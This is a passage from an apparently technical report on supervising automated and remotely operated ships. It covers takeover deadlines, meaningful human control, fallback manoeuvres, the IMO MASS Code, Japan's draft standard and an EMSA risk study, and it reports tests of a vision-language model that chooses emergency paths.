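In some situations, the supervisor couldn't do the job even with an hour to spare.

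Without a working link, T_MR is infinite for a supervisor ashore. If nobody aboard can take over either, the ship moves to the last column of the grid, where only full automation is possible. Porathe expects link failures to happen and requests for help to go unanswered, which leaves the automation in control whether or not its designers intended this. A partial failure can be almost as bad. If the ship can no longer send radar or camera pictures, the supervisor doesn't know what route to give it, even if it can still receive one.

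Links are also likely to fail when the supervisor most needs them, because a fire can destroy the antenna cable and a storm can disturb the signal. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated emergency on an uncrewed river ferry in which a person fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate, and the ferry lost contact with the shore. Professional rescuers took part, along with people playing the ROC operator and the passengers. An assessment of supervision based on the link's usual quality will miss emergencies that coincide with a lost link.

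A supervisor can have a perfect connection to the ship and still lack the information to judge what the automation is doing. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the problem four decades later. If a screen shows the chosen track but not the boats and rules that led to the choice, even an experienced officer has no basis for disagreeing with it.

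At other times, the supervisor understands the situation but has no useful action left. Viking Sky dropped both anchors and kept drifting towards land. Until the engines restarted, even a remote supervisor who could see the danger clearly could have done little except call for rescue. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. By the same standard, an automated ship should stay out of a channel where a rudder failure would put it aground before anyone could act.

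Sometimes neither the system nor the supervisor notices that the ship has left the ODD, so the system issues no request to intervene and the supervisor has none to answer. SINTEF's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* cites the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which US investigators attributed partly to the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. The cable to the satellite antenna had come loose, and the navigation system went on estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers had more than a day to notice, far longer than any T_MR, but they trusted the position on the screen until the ship hit a shoal near Nantucket.

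Unlike the boats behind the island, this error was detectable using other instruments on the bridge. An automatic comparison of two independent positions would have triggered an ordinary alarm with plenty of time to respond. Designers should therefore check whether an exit that seems undetectable could be detected by a method nobody has set up.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers discuss the same problem under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means that a person should be close enough to a machine's decisions to be fairly held responsible for them. Otherwise there may be a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

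In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful human control is unworkable in some maritime uses, and they describe several obstacles to it. They say it requires a person who takes a significant part in the decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them.

One obstacle is rubber stamping, where a person approves decisions without the knowledge or time to assess them. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Even an expert with enough time may give the machine's output too much weight because of automation bias. Another obstacle is communication. Bandwidth at sea is limited, and radio hardly works underwater, so the operator of an underwater vehicle often can't follow its decisions. Albrecht and colleagues add that people ashore lack the feel of the ship.

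Albrecht and colleagues' most general argument is that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Owners use highly autonomous systems because these systems are faster or more accurate than people, or because they keep people out of danger. Much of that advantage is lost if a person has to check every important decision, but the check becomes a formality if the system keeps working at full speed.

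The argument about rubber stamping is strong, and the timing criterion makes it more precise. A supervisor who has one minute to assess an encounter that takes three minutes to understand can only rubber-stamp the automation's decision, however well qualified they are. The evidence on automation bias supports the weaker claim that bias makes supervision worse but not impossible, because the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation still caught most of the events that their aid failed to announce.

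How much bandwidth a supervisor needs depends on the task. Steering by hand over a camera link needs a fast, steady connection, but sending a new route or an alarm with the positions of a few ships takes very little data. The bandwidth objection is therefore much stronger for underwater vehicles than for surface ships under indirect remote control. It becomes somewhat stronger for those ships when the supervisor wants live pictures to check whether an alarm is right.

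Constrained autonomy, as Rødseth and Wennersberg describe it, may avoid the dilemma. Either the automation or the operator is in control at any time, and the operator takes over when conditions reach the agreed limits, so nobody has to check a stream of automated decisions. The automation can work at full speed inside those limits, and the operator has real control outside them, provided the deadline for taking over is long enough.

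Albrecht and colleagues could reply that this leaves the gap open for everything the automation does within its limits. A comparison with conventional ships only partly answers that objection. People still consider a master to be in command while he or she sleeps and a junior officer steers, but the junior officer, unlike software, can also be blamed for a bad decision. If an automated ship hits a kayak while operating within its approved limits and hasn't called the supervisor, it would be unfair to blame the supervisor for the manoeuvre.

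Someone can still be responsible when the supervisor can't help, because people chose the limits, approved them and planned the route. Albrecht and colleagues call control over when and how to use a system "human-in-command", and regard it as incompatible with meaningful human control because the person has no part in the individual decisions. For the fishing boats, though, it was the only kind of control that could have worked, because the supervisor had only a minute and a half. The dispute is partly about whether control has to be close to the decision or only has to be effective. Effectiveness matters more for preventing accidents, but closeness also matters when deciding whom to blame. An owner shouldn't be able to pass responsibility to a supervisor who couldn't have prevented the accident.

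Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues instead that greater autonomy changes people's role without making them less important, because they intervene less often but face more complex, urgent and consequential decisions. This is probably true, and it supports the need for human control, but it gives no reason to think that people can provide it. A supervisor is least likely to be ready when decisions are rarer, harder and more urgent.

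Where the ethical stakes are especially high, as with weapons, Albrecht and colleagues would rule out highly autonomous systems and have software support human decisions instead. Elsewhere, they accept forms of oversight other than close human control if the owner can clearly demonstrate sufficient safety. This is hard to demonstrate because measuring rare failures takes a lot of sailing. Rødseth and Wennersberg add that even a highly automated ship will eventually fail in a way that requires people to restore or salvage the ship.

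On balance, Albrecht and colleagues are right that human control is unworkable in some maritime uses, but "maritime use" is too broad a category for deciding which. A supervisor may be able to control a ship on the open sea at noon but not the same ship beside an island in the evening.

### Questions for deciding whether a person can do the task

An owner or approving authority can ask the following questions about one supervisory task at a time, such as "take over when the traffic becomes too dense on this leg". They come in this order because measuring a response time is pointless if nobody will notice the problem or nobody can do anything about it. If any answer is no, the owner has to change the route, speed, equipment or staffing, or treat the ship as having no supervisor in that situation.

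1. Will the system or a person detect the problem before the last safe moment to act? For boats hidden behind an island, the answer may be no, and the remaining questions don't matter.
2. Will an action that helps still be available when the supervisor is ready? A ship without propulsion near rocks may have none.
3. Can the supervisor carry out this action from where they are, with the authority they have, over a link that works in the conditions that cause the problem?
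4. Does the supervisor get enough information to disagree with the automation, including some that doesn't come from the system that may have failed?
5. Can the automation calculate how long it can keep the ship safe, including against dangers it can't yet detect? If it can't, a person has to stay at the controls and watch that ship alone.
6. For each function, is the deadline, minus any delay in the alarm, longer than the longest time needed by the person who would respond? An average response time doesn't answer this.
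7. Is the deadline still long enough if the supervisor is already helping another ship, or if every ship in the group calls at once?
8. Has the owner tested these answers with tired, busy people and degraded equipment? If all the tests took place on quiet afternoons, the owner knows only that the supervisor can do the job on quiet afternoons.

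## What the ship does when nobody can take over in time

On the evening with the fishing boats, even an idle supervisor could not have taken over in time. In such a case the automation has to put the ship into a fallback state by itself, and the designers must decide beforehand what that state should be.

### From the alarm to the fallback

Rødseth and colleagues describe the sequence as four states of the software that steers the ship:

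1. Idle: the software waits for the supervisor to give it control.
2. Automatic navigation: the software steers. If the traffic becomes too dense, it sends a request to intervene.
3. Transfer of control: the software keeps steering while it waits for the supervisor.
4. Minimum risk condition: if the response deadline passes and nobody has taken control, the software carries out the fallback. For example, it stops the ship and holds its position until the supervisor takes over.

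The transfer of control is the weakest part of this sequence. If the software requests a takeover only after traffic has exceeded the limit, it has to steer in conditions it isn't approved for until someone takes control. This is another reason to call the supervisor while the ship is still inside its operational design domain (ODD).

How long the software can wait also depends on which fallback comes next. The deadline for the fishing boats was one and a half minutes, on the assumption that the last safe manoeuvre could begin 0.4 nautical miles from them. A turn might still work at that distance, but stopping takes longer. Say the example ship needs three minutes to stop from 12 knots, slowing at a steady rate. It covers 0.3 nautical miles in that time, and boats coming towards it at 12 knots cover another 0.6. To be stationary before they arrive, it has to start slowing when they are 0.9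 nautical miles away. They appear at 1 nautical mile and the gap closes by 0.4 a minute, so the software can wait for only

(1 − 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.25 minutes

or 15 seconds. It would usually be better to start slowing down as soon as the request goes out, since the supervisor can cancel this if it proves unnecessary.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on how vehicles handle faults, gives a precise condition for a fallback manoeuvre. Let x(t) be the vehicle's state at time t, X_safe the set of safe states, and X_MRC the set of minimum risk conditions. The manoeuvre has to reach a minimum risk condition within some finite time T:

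x(t) ∈ X_safe for every t from 0 to T

x(T) ∈ X_MRC, where X_MRC ⊆ X_safe

The vehicle therefore has to be safe throughout the manoeuvre, not only at the end. The review also assumes that the vehicle can remain in X_MRC once it gets there. A car on the hard shoulder can usually do so with its brakes on, but a ship holding its position needs working thrusters and will drift if the wind becomes too strong for them.

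Rødseth and colleagues use the term "minimum risk condition" because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may have no fully safe condition to enter. A DNV study for EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, likewise calls it a "safe(r) state". Among car engineers, Stolte and colleagues (cited in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*) hold that a minimal risk condition isn't a safe state if the remaining risk is higher than people accept.

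### Degraded, fallback and unsafe states

IMO's MASS Code distinguishes three kinds of trouble, and a radar failure on the example ship can illustrate two of them.

Suppose one of the ship's two radars fails on a quiet leg. The navigation software is then outside its ODD, which requires both. But the supervisor is free, takes control and navigates with the remaining radar. The operational envelope (OE) provides for this, so the ship is only in a degraded state and can continue its voyage.

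Now suppose the same radar fails, but this time the supervisor is berthing another ship and can't respond before the deadline. The OE assigns navigation to the supervisor, who isn't available, so the ship can't stay within the OE. It enters a fallback state, in which it slows down and holds its position.

A ship is in an unsafe state if it is outside its OE, hasn't reached a fallback state, and could have an accident as a direct result. This would happen if the thrusters failed while the ship was holding its position and the wind pushed it towards rocks. The Code calls for a contingency plan when a ship deviates beyond its fallback state. Here the plan might be to drop the anchor and call a tug.

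The Code isn't entirely consistent about these terms. Its chapter on system design describes continued operation at a "reduced performance level" as a fallback state, although under the Code's definitions this would often be a degraded state. The difference matters to an owner because a ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage, while a ship in a fallback state has to wait until it can return to its OE.

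In Japan, "fallback" has yet another meaning. The DFFAS+ Consortium, which develops automated ships within the MEGURI2040 programme, uses it for two ways of operating that require a person's full attention. In one, the system follows a set track while the person watches. In the other, the person steers. Another of the consortium's presentations explains the reasoning, which is that the bridge may be empty but people remain on board and return to normal watchkeeping in an emergency. This is sensible for a crewed ship, but it can't help when nobody can reach the bridge in time.

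### Where each fallback is dangerous

Designers can choose from several fallbacks, and each of them is the wrong choice somewhere.

| Fallback | Where it works best | Where it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | Traffic ahead and plenty of room | Strong wind or current, because the rudder has less effect at low speed |
| Hold position | Sheltered water away from traffic | A traffic lane, or wind too strong for the thrusters |
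| Anchor | Shallow water with a firm seabed | A deep fjord, a narrow channel, or water above cables and pipelines |
| Follow a safe track | A clear route, with working steering and sensors | Traffic crossing the track, or an error in the ship's position |
| Return | Easy water behind the ship | A worsening fault, or the same heavy traffic on the way back |

Slowing down can confuse other mariners. When two ships are on crossing courses, the COLREGs normally require one to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. If the ship that should keep its speed suddenly slows down, the other may turn into its path while trying to pass behind or ahead of it. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), which designs emergency manoeuvres for ships, includes situations in which accelerating briefly resolves the emergency, while steering behind the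 other vessel would be a long detour. It also notes that planners for cars, aircraft and robots look for states that remain safe indefinitely, but that its own emergency manoeuvres could not be verified to minimise risk.

When a ship stops in a traffic lane, every following ship has to detect and avoid it. If four ships an hour use the lane and help takes two hours to arrive, eight ships have to steer around it. If the ship can leave the lane by moving one nautical mile at 5 knots, it is in the way for 12 minutes and probably meets only one other ship. Moving is much safer here, provided that the ship can still detect other traffic and steer. With a failed rudder, it might have to stop where it is and warn other ships.

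The right fallback depends on place, weather, traffic and the fault itself. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, make a related point about self-driving cars, where the equipment that has to survive a fault depends on whether the car should then continue in a limited way or only perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. On a ship, anchoring needs a working windlass and a suitable seabed. Holding position needs thrusters, electrical power and reliable position data, possibly for hours. Returning to port needs almost everything normal navigation needs.

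IMO expects designers to plan for these differences. The record that comes with the ship's certificate lists the conditions for entering each fallback, how each fallback varies with the phase of the voyage, and which one the ship should try first. The ship should be able to anchor by itself or by remote command during a fallback. A risk assessment may also show that it needs more than one independent fallback at all times. Holding position and returning to port aren't independent if both need the same engine room, because a fire there could prevent both.

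Under the Code, the navigation system shouldn't be able to use a modified voyage plan without the master's approval. This is a problem for a fallback that changes the route, because the ship needs the fallback when it can't get an answer. The practical solution is for the master to approve the alternative tracks, and the conditions for using them, before departure.

For the example ship, such a plan might specify holding position on a quiet sheltered leg, turning back along its track if boats block the fairway ahead, and anchoring if the engine fails in less than 50 metres of water. In the deep part of the fjord, where the anchor can't reach the bottom, an engine failure would leave the ship with no good fallback. To cover that case, the owner would need a second source of propulsion, or a tug close enough to arrive before the ship drifted ashore.

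### Losing the link to shore

If the radio link fails, the request to intervene can't reach the supervisor. The example ship can still alert the two people aboard. Unless they are qualified to navigate, though, waiting in the transfer state helps only if the link is likely to return before the deadline.

Under Chapter 17 of the Code, the owner should set connectivity requirements for each voyage phase and mode of operation, taking into account bandwidth, delay and weather. A single failure shouldn't reduce the connection's capacity. If capacity falls anyway, the most important data should get through first, so an alarm with the positions of nearby boats should have priority over a routine engine report. The ship and the remote operations centre (ROC) should also monitor connection quality, and there should be measures in place for a disconnection, including a fallback "when necessary".

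Designers can choose how long the ship continues after losing its link to the supervisor before it starts a fallback. If every dropout of a few seconds triggered one, the ship might keep stopping in front of other traffic. On an easy leg, it could reasonably continue for several minutes without a link, as long as the automation stays inside its operational design domain and nothing ahead is likely to need a person. Before a narrow passage, it should stop or turn back at once, while it still has room.

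The single-failure requirement gives limited protection. A ship with two radios from different manufacturers can still communicate if one fails, but not if a fire burns through both antenna cables. Under the Code's chapter on risk assessment, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which partly fills this gap. The machinery should also tolerate a lost link, so that the engines don't shut down merely because the shore has stopped sending data.

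In a cyberattack on the ROC, the link still works, but what comes through it can't be trusted. The Code calls for a separate way to cut off communications and control from the compromised centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state, or somebody at another location, possibly on board, should take control. The ship may have to stay in the fallback state for many hours, until people have checked that the centre is secure.

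MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remotely operated inland vessels and considers a total loss of the data connection a critical concern. It concludes that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track. Keeping an operator in the wheelhouse cancels most of the saving expected from remote operation.

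### Choosing a manoeuvre with a vision-language model

A fixed list of fallbacks may not suit an unusual hazard, such as divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping to wait for a person is not always possible and can increase the danger. Their system, Semantic Lookout, uses a vision-language model to choose a cautious manoeuvre for the time between the alarm and the human takeover.

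The system takes one picture from a forward-facing camera. Conventional software identifies the water and draws up to 15 short, straight paths across it, leaving out any that pass too close to land or other objects. The model receives the picture with the numbered paths and returns a few words on what it recognises, what this implies and what the vessel should do. It then selects either a path or holding position. The vessel follows a selected path at 1 knot. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds its position.

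This design limits the harm the model can do, because the model can't create a path across a beach. But the system leaves out good options. The camera doesn't cover the area behind the vessel, so no path leads directly away from a fire ahead. The model also chooses only once and can't revise its choice if the hazard moves.

The 40 test scenes came from a harbour in Norway. Ten each showed a flag that warns of divers, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The researchers photographed the first two kinds and used an AI image editor to add the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene and which was best. The table compares their judgement with two simple rules and with the best model's choices, taking the majority of three answers.

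| Way of choosing | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either rule, but in about a third of the scenes it chose a path that people did not consider acceptable. With only 40 scenes, part of its lead could be chance. Holding position was unacceptable in more than half of the scenes, but the hazards were deliberately unusual, so that figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

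Models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. A second judge, also a language model, scored their understanding by comparing each answer with a description written by people. The highest average score was 0.87 out of 1, with a delay of 30 to 59 seconds, while a faster model scored 0.83 in under six seconds. The model in the table took about 16 seconds.

Small, unfamiliar signs of danger caused most of the failures. About 64% of the answers on diver flags ranked in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% of those on fires. Models often mistook the flag, or a distant person in the water, for a buoy. Some then recommended slowing down or keeping clear without having recognised the hazard. A supervisor who reads such advice may think the system has understood the scene. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may recognise more.

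In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. The direction is better, but a few metres would make little difference to a large ship near a burning tanker.

### Tests on the water

Christensen and colleagues also tried the whole sequence in the harbour with the research ferry milliAmpère. In each of five runs with a diver flag, the system selected a manoeuvre, the ferry began to carry it out, and an operator ashore took control and brought it to the dock. But a researcher raised the alarm by hand, so the runs didn't test whether the ferry would have detected the flag by itself.

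The model took about 30 seconds to respond. The delay did no harm to a small ferry that started from rest, but a ship at 12 knots travels 185 metres in that time. The delay would also use up a third of the ninety-second deadline on the evening with the fishing boats. The researchers recommend a model that responds in under ten seconds, with repeated checks, and a slower one when there is time.

The override has a weakness too. The ferry combines the commands from the software and the joystick:

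command = (1 − α) × software + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 as the operator takes over. At first, the software's command has full weight and the joystick's has half, so even if the operator pushes the joystick fully against the software, half of the software's command remains until α increases. The gradual change makes the handover smooth and lets the ferry return to automatic control if the signal fails partway through. But under the MASS Code, an override should "allow for control to be taken immediately", and a gradual transition fits this badly in an emergency.

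The tests also used models that the researchers accessed over the internet. A ship set up this way would lose both its supervisor and the system that chooses its manoeuvre if its connection failed, and would then hold its position. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that can run on board.

Detailed results from larger ships are scarce. The inspections of the four MEGURI2040 ships, which the Nippon Foundation (2026) reported complete in March, may have covered fallbacks. But other designers need to know how a ship behaved when its link failed and how long it could hold its position in a strong wind, and they can't learn that from a certificate.

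### How far a fallback can rescue a weak design

A good fallback can make up for a slow supervisor. Suppose a ship's automation can cope for eight minutes, but its crew need 20 minutes to reach the bridge. If the ship can safely hold its position for an hour after those eight minutes, the crew have 68 minutes in total. They no longer have to prevent an accident at the last moment, and they have time to find out what went wrong and get the ship moving again.

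Relying on fallbacks works only if they are rare or very safe. In the earlier example, one supervisor with ten ships missed about four deadlines a week, or 208 a year, each triggering a fallback. If one fallback in 10,000 ended in an accident, the fleet would have an accident about every 48 years; at one in 1,000, it would have one about every five years. Nobody has published enough trials to show which rate is closer to the truth. IMO describes the fallback as an "additional mitigation layer", so an owner who expects to use it several times a week is relying on a backup as part of normal operation.

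A fallback helps much less when the system fails to detect a problem. In an earlier example, between 115 and 145 of every 1,000 exits from the ODD got no response. The supervisor had ignored the alarm in 95 of these, and a perfect fallback would deal with all 95, because the software can detect that nobody has answered. It would do nothing about the other 20 to 50, which neither the system nor the supervisor detected, because the software stays in automatic navigation and the deadline never starts to run.

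A fallback can also act on the same false information that hid the problem. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal, it was miles from where its navigation system placed it, so a "safe track" based on that position could have led it onto the same shoal.

Slowing down near islands doesn't depend on the monitor if the ship does it every time, whether or not it has detected boats. The ship could also wait outside each difficult leg until the supervisor has confirmed that the picture makes sense. On most voyages, the ship would lose some time even though there is nothing behind the island.

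## What regulators and operators require of supervised ships

A ship that waits outside a difficult leg for its supervisor to check the situation needs someone ashore who is free to do so. The MASS Code does not specify how many people this takes, a response time in minutes, or a maximum number of ships per operator. The owner proposes the staffing, and the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, decides whether to approve it. Several documents give the flag state an opportunity to ask whether a supervisor can respond in time, but none requires it to.

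### Certificates and manning documents

Under IMO's rules, a remote operations centre (ROC) needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Before issuing one, the flag state's administration, or an organisation it recognises, inspects the centre and tests whether it works with that ship. A record attached to the certificate lists any restrictions on the centre. The form's examples of restrictions are geographical limits, the "human element" and the number of control stations, so an authority could use it to limit each operator to two ships.

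A minimum safe manning document specifies the smallest crew with which a ship may operate. An automated ship's document also states whether someone on board or a remote operator fills each position. The ROC has a separate manning document for each ship it runs. Whoever sets the staffing levels should consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation.

Suppose the example ship and the two others that share its supervisor fly three different flags, and each ship's manning document for the ROC calls for one navigator on watch. The documents alone don't show whether this means three navigators or one shared by all three ships. The MASS Code addresses this by requiring a centre that runs several ships to have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every administration that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan, so all three should be able to see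 that one navigator serves three ships, and any of them can object.

The Code does not specify what else the plan should contain. An owner could submit a duty roster that shows who is at each desk but not what that person does when two ships call at the same time. An authority that wants to know whether supervision is feasible should ask for both.

### When a centre takes on a second ship

IMO says that some changes may call for a review of an approval, for example when a centre approved for one ship adds another. "May" is weak here, because with two ships the supervisor can be busy with one when the other needs help. The original assessment had no reason to consider that delay, and third and fourth ships only make it more frequent.

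The paperwork partly makes up for this. The second ship needs its own ROC certificate and manning document, and the centre now needs a master plan. The first ship's administration must also approve that plan, so it finds out about the second ship even if nobody repeats the risk assessment.

The Code's examples of changes that call for an additional survey of a ship include any change to the list of remote operations centres that work with it. The examples do not explicitly include giving the existing supervisor more ships, although that might count as a change to the concept of operations. Adding ships could easily lengthen the supervisor's response time more than moving to an identical centre would.

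### Who may keep the watch, and from where

Remote operators may keep a watch from the ROC, alone or with crew on board. They need at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires for the same work at sea, plus training in remote operation. Before they take over a watch, they should have enough time to establish situation awareness. Owners can provide this time at planned changes of watch by overlapping shifts, but the overlap does not give time to an operator who gets an alarm from a ship they have not looked at for an hour.

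One rule in the manning chapter comes close to requiring that a takeover be feasible. Under it, remote operators should not receive any task that, because of the characteristics of the ROC or the ship, "cannot be discharged safely and effectively from the ROC". On the leg beside the island, even a supervisor with nothing else to do would have been too late, so the owner should not assign this takeover to anyone ashore. The wording does leave room for the owner to argue that the hidden boats are a characteristic of the fjord, not of the ship or the ROC, but that argument is weak because the ship's speed and sensors determine how much warning it gets.

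The rules also allow the master to work from an ROC, but if there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too. The example ship would break this rule unless one of the two people living aboard were its master. A master asleep in a cabin could not have reached the bridge in time for the fishing boats, but could deal with slower problems, such as a lost link on an easy leg. The rule also reduces the saving from remote supervision, because many owners will want at least a small maintenance crew aboard. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, but the chapter does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

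Officers normally need recent sea service to renew their certificates, but the flag state may accept experience in an ROC instead. This is convenient for staff who live ashore, but it means that an officer could keep a valid certificate after years of hardly ever handling a ship. A flag state that accepts ROC experience would do well to also require simulator exercises in manual control.

Under the chapter on remote operations, only one place may control a ship at a time, both the ship and the ROC should show which place that is, and the ship should stay under control throughout a transfer. These rules would stop the supervisor and a colleague from both steering the berthing ship. But they don't limit how long the transfer takes, and handing over the berthing took three of the six minutes in the example ship's timetable.

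### Why there is no number

IMO wrote the Code as a set of goals so that it would fit different technologies. A single response time or a single limit on ships per operator would be hard to justify, because conditions in mid-ocean and in a harbour differ so much.

This is a good reason not to put one number in the Code, but a weak reason not to make each applicant state their own. The Code already requires applicants to submit a summary of which tasks people and machines perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, which should allow the authority to evaluate the operators' expected workload. Applicants also need a plan for testing the ship. The items it should cover include unexpected inputs, equipment faults and fallback states, but the list does not mention how long an operator takes to respond.

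An authority could easily add timing of remote operators' responses, since operators should take part in tests of "real-case scenarios" before the systems are certified. A ship can sail during this stage with a provisional certificate, which limits the tests to a particular area and period. IMO adds that simulation should not replace full-scale tests. Both are necessary for testing operator response, because nobody should stage two real emergencies at once to measure how long the second ship waits.

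### Japan's draft standard

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, has proposed something closer to a timing requirement. Its draft revision of the country's safety standard for automated ships, *自動運航船安全基準の修正案*, mostly follows an earlier draft of the MASS Code but is more specific about takeovers.

| Subject | MASS Code | Japanese draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to take over | "Ample", with no figure | The applicant has to set it clearly |
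| Alarm before the automation leaves its ODD | An example for "specific consideration" | Required when the system foresees an exit |
| Loss of the link to shore | Measures to deal with it, including a fallback when necessary | People on board have to be able to do all necessary deck and engine work |
| Storage of operating data | At least 30 days | At least two years |

Under the draft, the applicant must also state the range within which actions such as collision avoidance are still possible. Together with the takeover time, this gives an inspector the two quantities that Rødseth and colleagues compare, the supervisor's response time and the ship's deadline. The ministry's existing guidelines already list handover time among the things to consider when setting the operational design domain (ODD). Designers who follow this guidance would set a smaller ODD for a crew that takes longer to respond.

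The draft is less clear about what the takeover time means. One commenter asked whether it was only the time the system needs to process a handover. MLIT replied that it was the standard time people take, and that it had nothing to do with human performance. Presumably the ministry wants a single figure for all officers. But a standard time is closer to an average than to the maximum that a safe design needs.

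The ministry can be relaxed about this because, as the row about the lost link shows, the draft has people ashore provide "remote support" to a crew who remain on board and can run the ship without them. An applicant therefore has to show that someone aboard can take over, which is much easier than showing that someone in an ROC can. Approval under such a standard is thus little evidence that a ship could do without its crew.

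The ministry's document reproduces parts of the draft MASS Code, including a passage that was weakened before adoption. Under the draft, "a sufficient number of dedicated human operators" should be operating the ship in an emergency until the emergency is over. Under the adopted text, dedicated operators should merely "be able to take control", and the reference to a sufficient number is gone. The draft wording would have required a centre supervising three ships to explain who would look after the other two during an emergency on one of them.

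### The European risk study

*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), written for EMSA, examined the arrangement that the earlier wording would have affected, a centre with three ships. The hypothetical ships are identical, uncrewed and 80 metres long, and they carry containers at 10 knots across the busy Kattegat between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. One navigator and one engineer supervise all three from Gothenburg, and the study adds two more people for round-the-clock operation. Four people covering two posts would each work 84 hours a week, which is hard to reconcile with the MASS Code's later rules on fatigue and rest.

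Eight people met for two days in October 2019 to identify hazards. Five came from DNV GL (now DNV) and the others from EMSA, the Norwegian Maritime Authority and a ship management company. They divided navigation into functions, such as detecting objects and keeping to the planned track. For each function, they wrote down what the operator would have to do, what information this required and how closely the operator would be watching. They then used prompts such as "check omitted" to work out how each task could go wrong.

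The discussion used five traffic situations as concrete examples. In one, the automated ship should give way to a vessel approaching from starboard, but a second vessel alongside and a third behind leave it nowhere to go. In another, the software can't tell kayaks from floating timber. The finished list had 50 entries, starting with an operator who is asleep and does not acknowledge a collision alarm.

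Øie and colleagues used 45 of these entries to build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Their tree starts from a failure to avoid a collision and has five main branches. In four of them, the ship fails to detect an object, analyse the situation, plan a manoeuvre or carry it out, and the operator fails to compensate. In the fifth, the centre can no longer supervise the ship, for example because of a power cut, a broken link or an absent operator, and the ship also fails to reach a minimum risk condition.

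The tree divides the operator's failure into two cases. Either the operator does not notice that the software has failed, or the operator notices but can't correct the failure. If n is the share of failures that the operator notices and c is the share of those that the operator can correct in time, then

P(operator fails) = (1 − n) + n(1 − c)

The study contains no probabilities because the team had no valid data and did not trust expert estimates. Invented figures still show why the division is useful. Suppose an operator notices 60% of failures and can correct 70% of those. The operator then fails in 58% of cases, and a better alarm that raises the share noticed to 95% reduces this to about 34%. On a leg where time is so short that the operator can correct only 10% of the failures they notice, the same alarm reduces the figure only from 94% to about 91%. An owner who improves the alarms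 without checking the time available may therefore spend money for little benefit.

The study team worried most about failures that the software does not detect, since no alarm sounds and the navigator is probably looking at another ship. They also doubted whether operators could respond even after an alarm. Unlike a captain called to the bridge, a remote operator has no officer on watch to ask, and may have to replay recordings to find out what has happened. If the software fails late, when the ship is already close to others, the operator must handle the heaviest workload in the least time.

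I think the concept has more serious problems than those reported in the study. Its ships can't always detect that their performance has deteriorated, and they carry on unless an operator interrupts them. Rødseth and colleagues would call this partial automation, which allows the person in charge only short absences. Yet the concept has one navigator for three ships. Øie and colleagues themselves conclude that two operators can't watch three ships all the time, so better procedures alone can't fix this arrangement.

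### Controls on response and capacity

To make operators' responses more reliable, the study recommends clear, prioritized alarms, displays that operators can understand quickly, and notice of the automation's important decisions before it carries them out. It also recommends that operators take manual control at scheduled intervals during normal voyages to maintain their skill. This last measure is cheap and would let the owner measure takeovers regularly.

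Other measures concern the centre's capacity:

- A strict limit on how many ships operators may control manually at once, based on their workload, the ships' abilities, the weather and traffic, and the screens available.
- Timetables that avoid having several ships manoeuvre in port at the same time.
- An off-duty operator on call near the centre.
- Enough training for the engineer to supervise navigation when the navigator is busy or absent.
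- A motion sensor that raises an alarm if the operator on watch falls asleep or stays away too long.

Timetabling is probably the best of these, because it prevents the conflict. The owner of the example ship could extend it by never letting one ship pass the island while another is berthing. The operator on call can help in a long emergency or replace a sick colleague, but is unlikely to arrive within an eight-minute deadline. The engineer may no longer be able to substitute for the navigator, because the MASS Code expects remote operators to hold the qualifications for whatever task they perform.

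The study also suggests that a critical event on one ship could send the rest of the fleet into a minimum risk condition, and that the centre might have an emergency stop button for all its ships. The operator would then not have to choose which ship to neglect. But at the earlier rate of 26 exits a year from the operating limits among three ships, treating each exit as critical would add 52 precautionary stops a year by ships with nothing wrong with them, some in heavy traffic off Gothenburg. The study also proposes keeping the other ships out of dense traffic until the operator is free, which would be safer.

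Øie and colleagues took their approach to fallbacks from DNV GL's 2018 guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships. In congested waters, they expect a ship to have at least two minimum risk conditions available at any time. Events that designers expect more than once a year should not force the ship into a minimum risk condition. This once-a-year limit is a useful check on staffing as well as equipment. In the earlier example of one supervisor with ten ships, missed deadlines caused 208 fallbacks a year, or about 21 per ship. By the guideline's standard, such frequent unavailability is part of normal operation, and the owner has to design for it or hire another supervisor.

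### Research on shore centres

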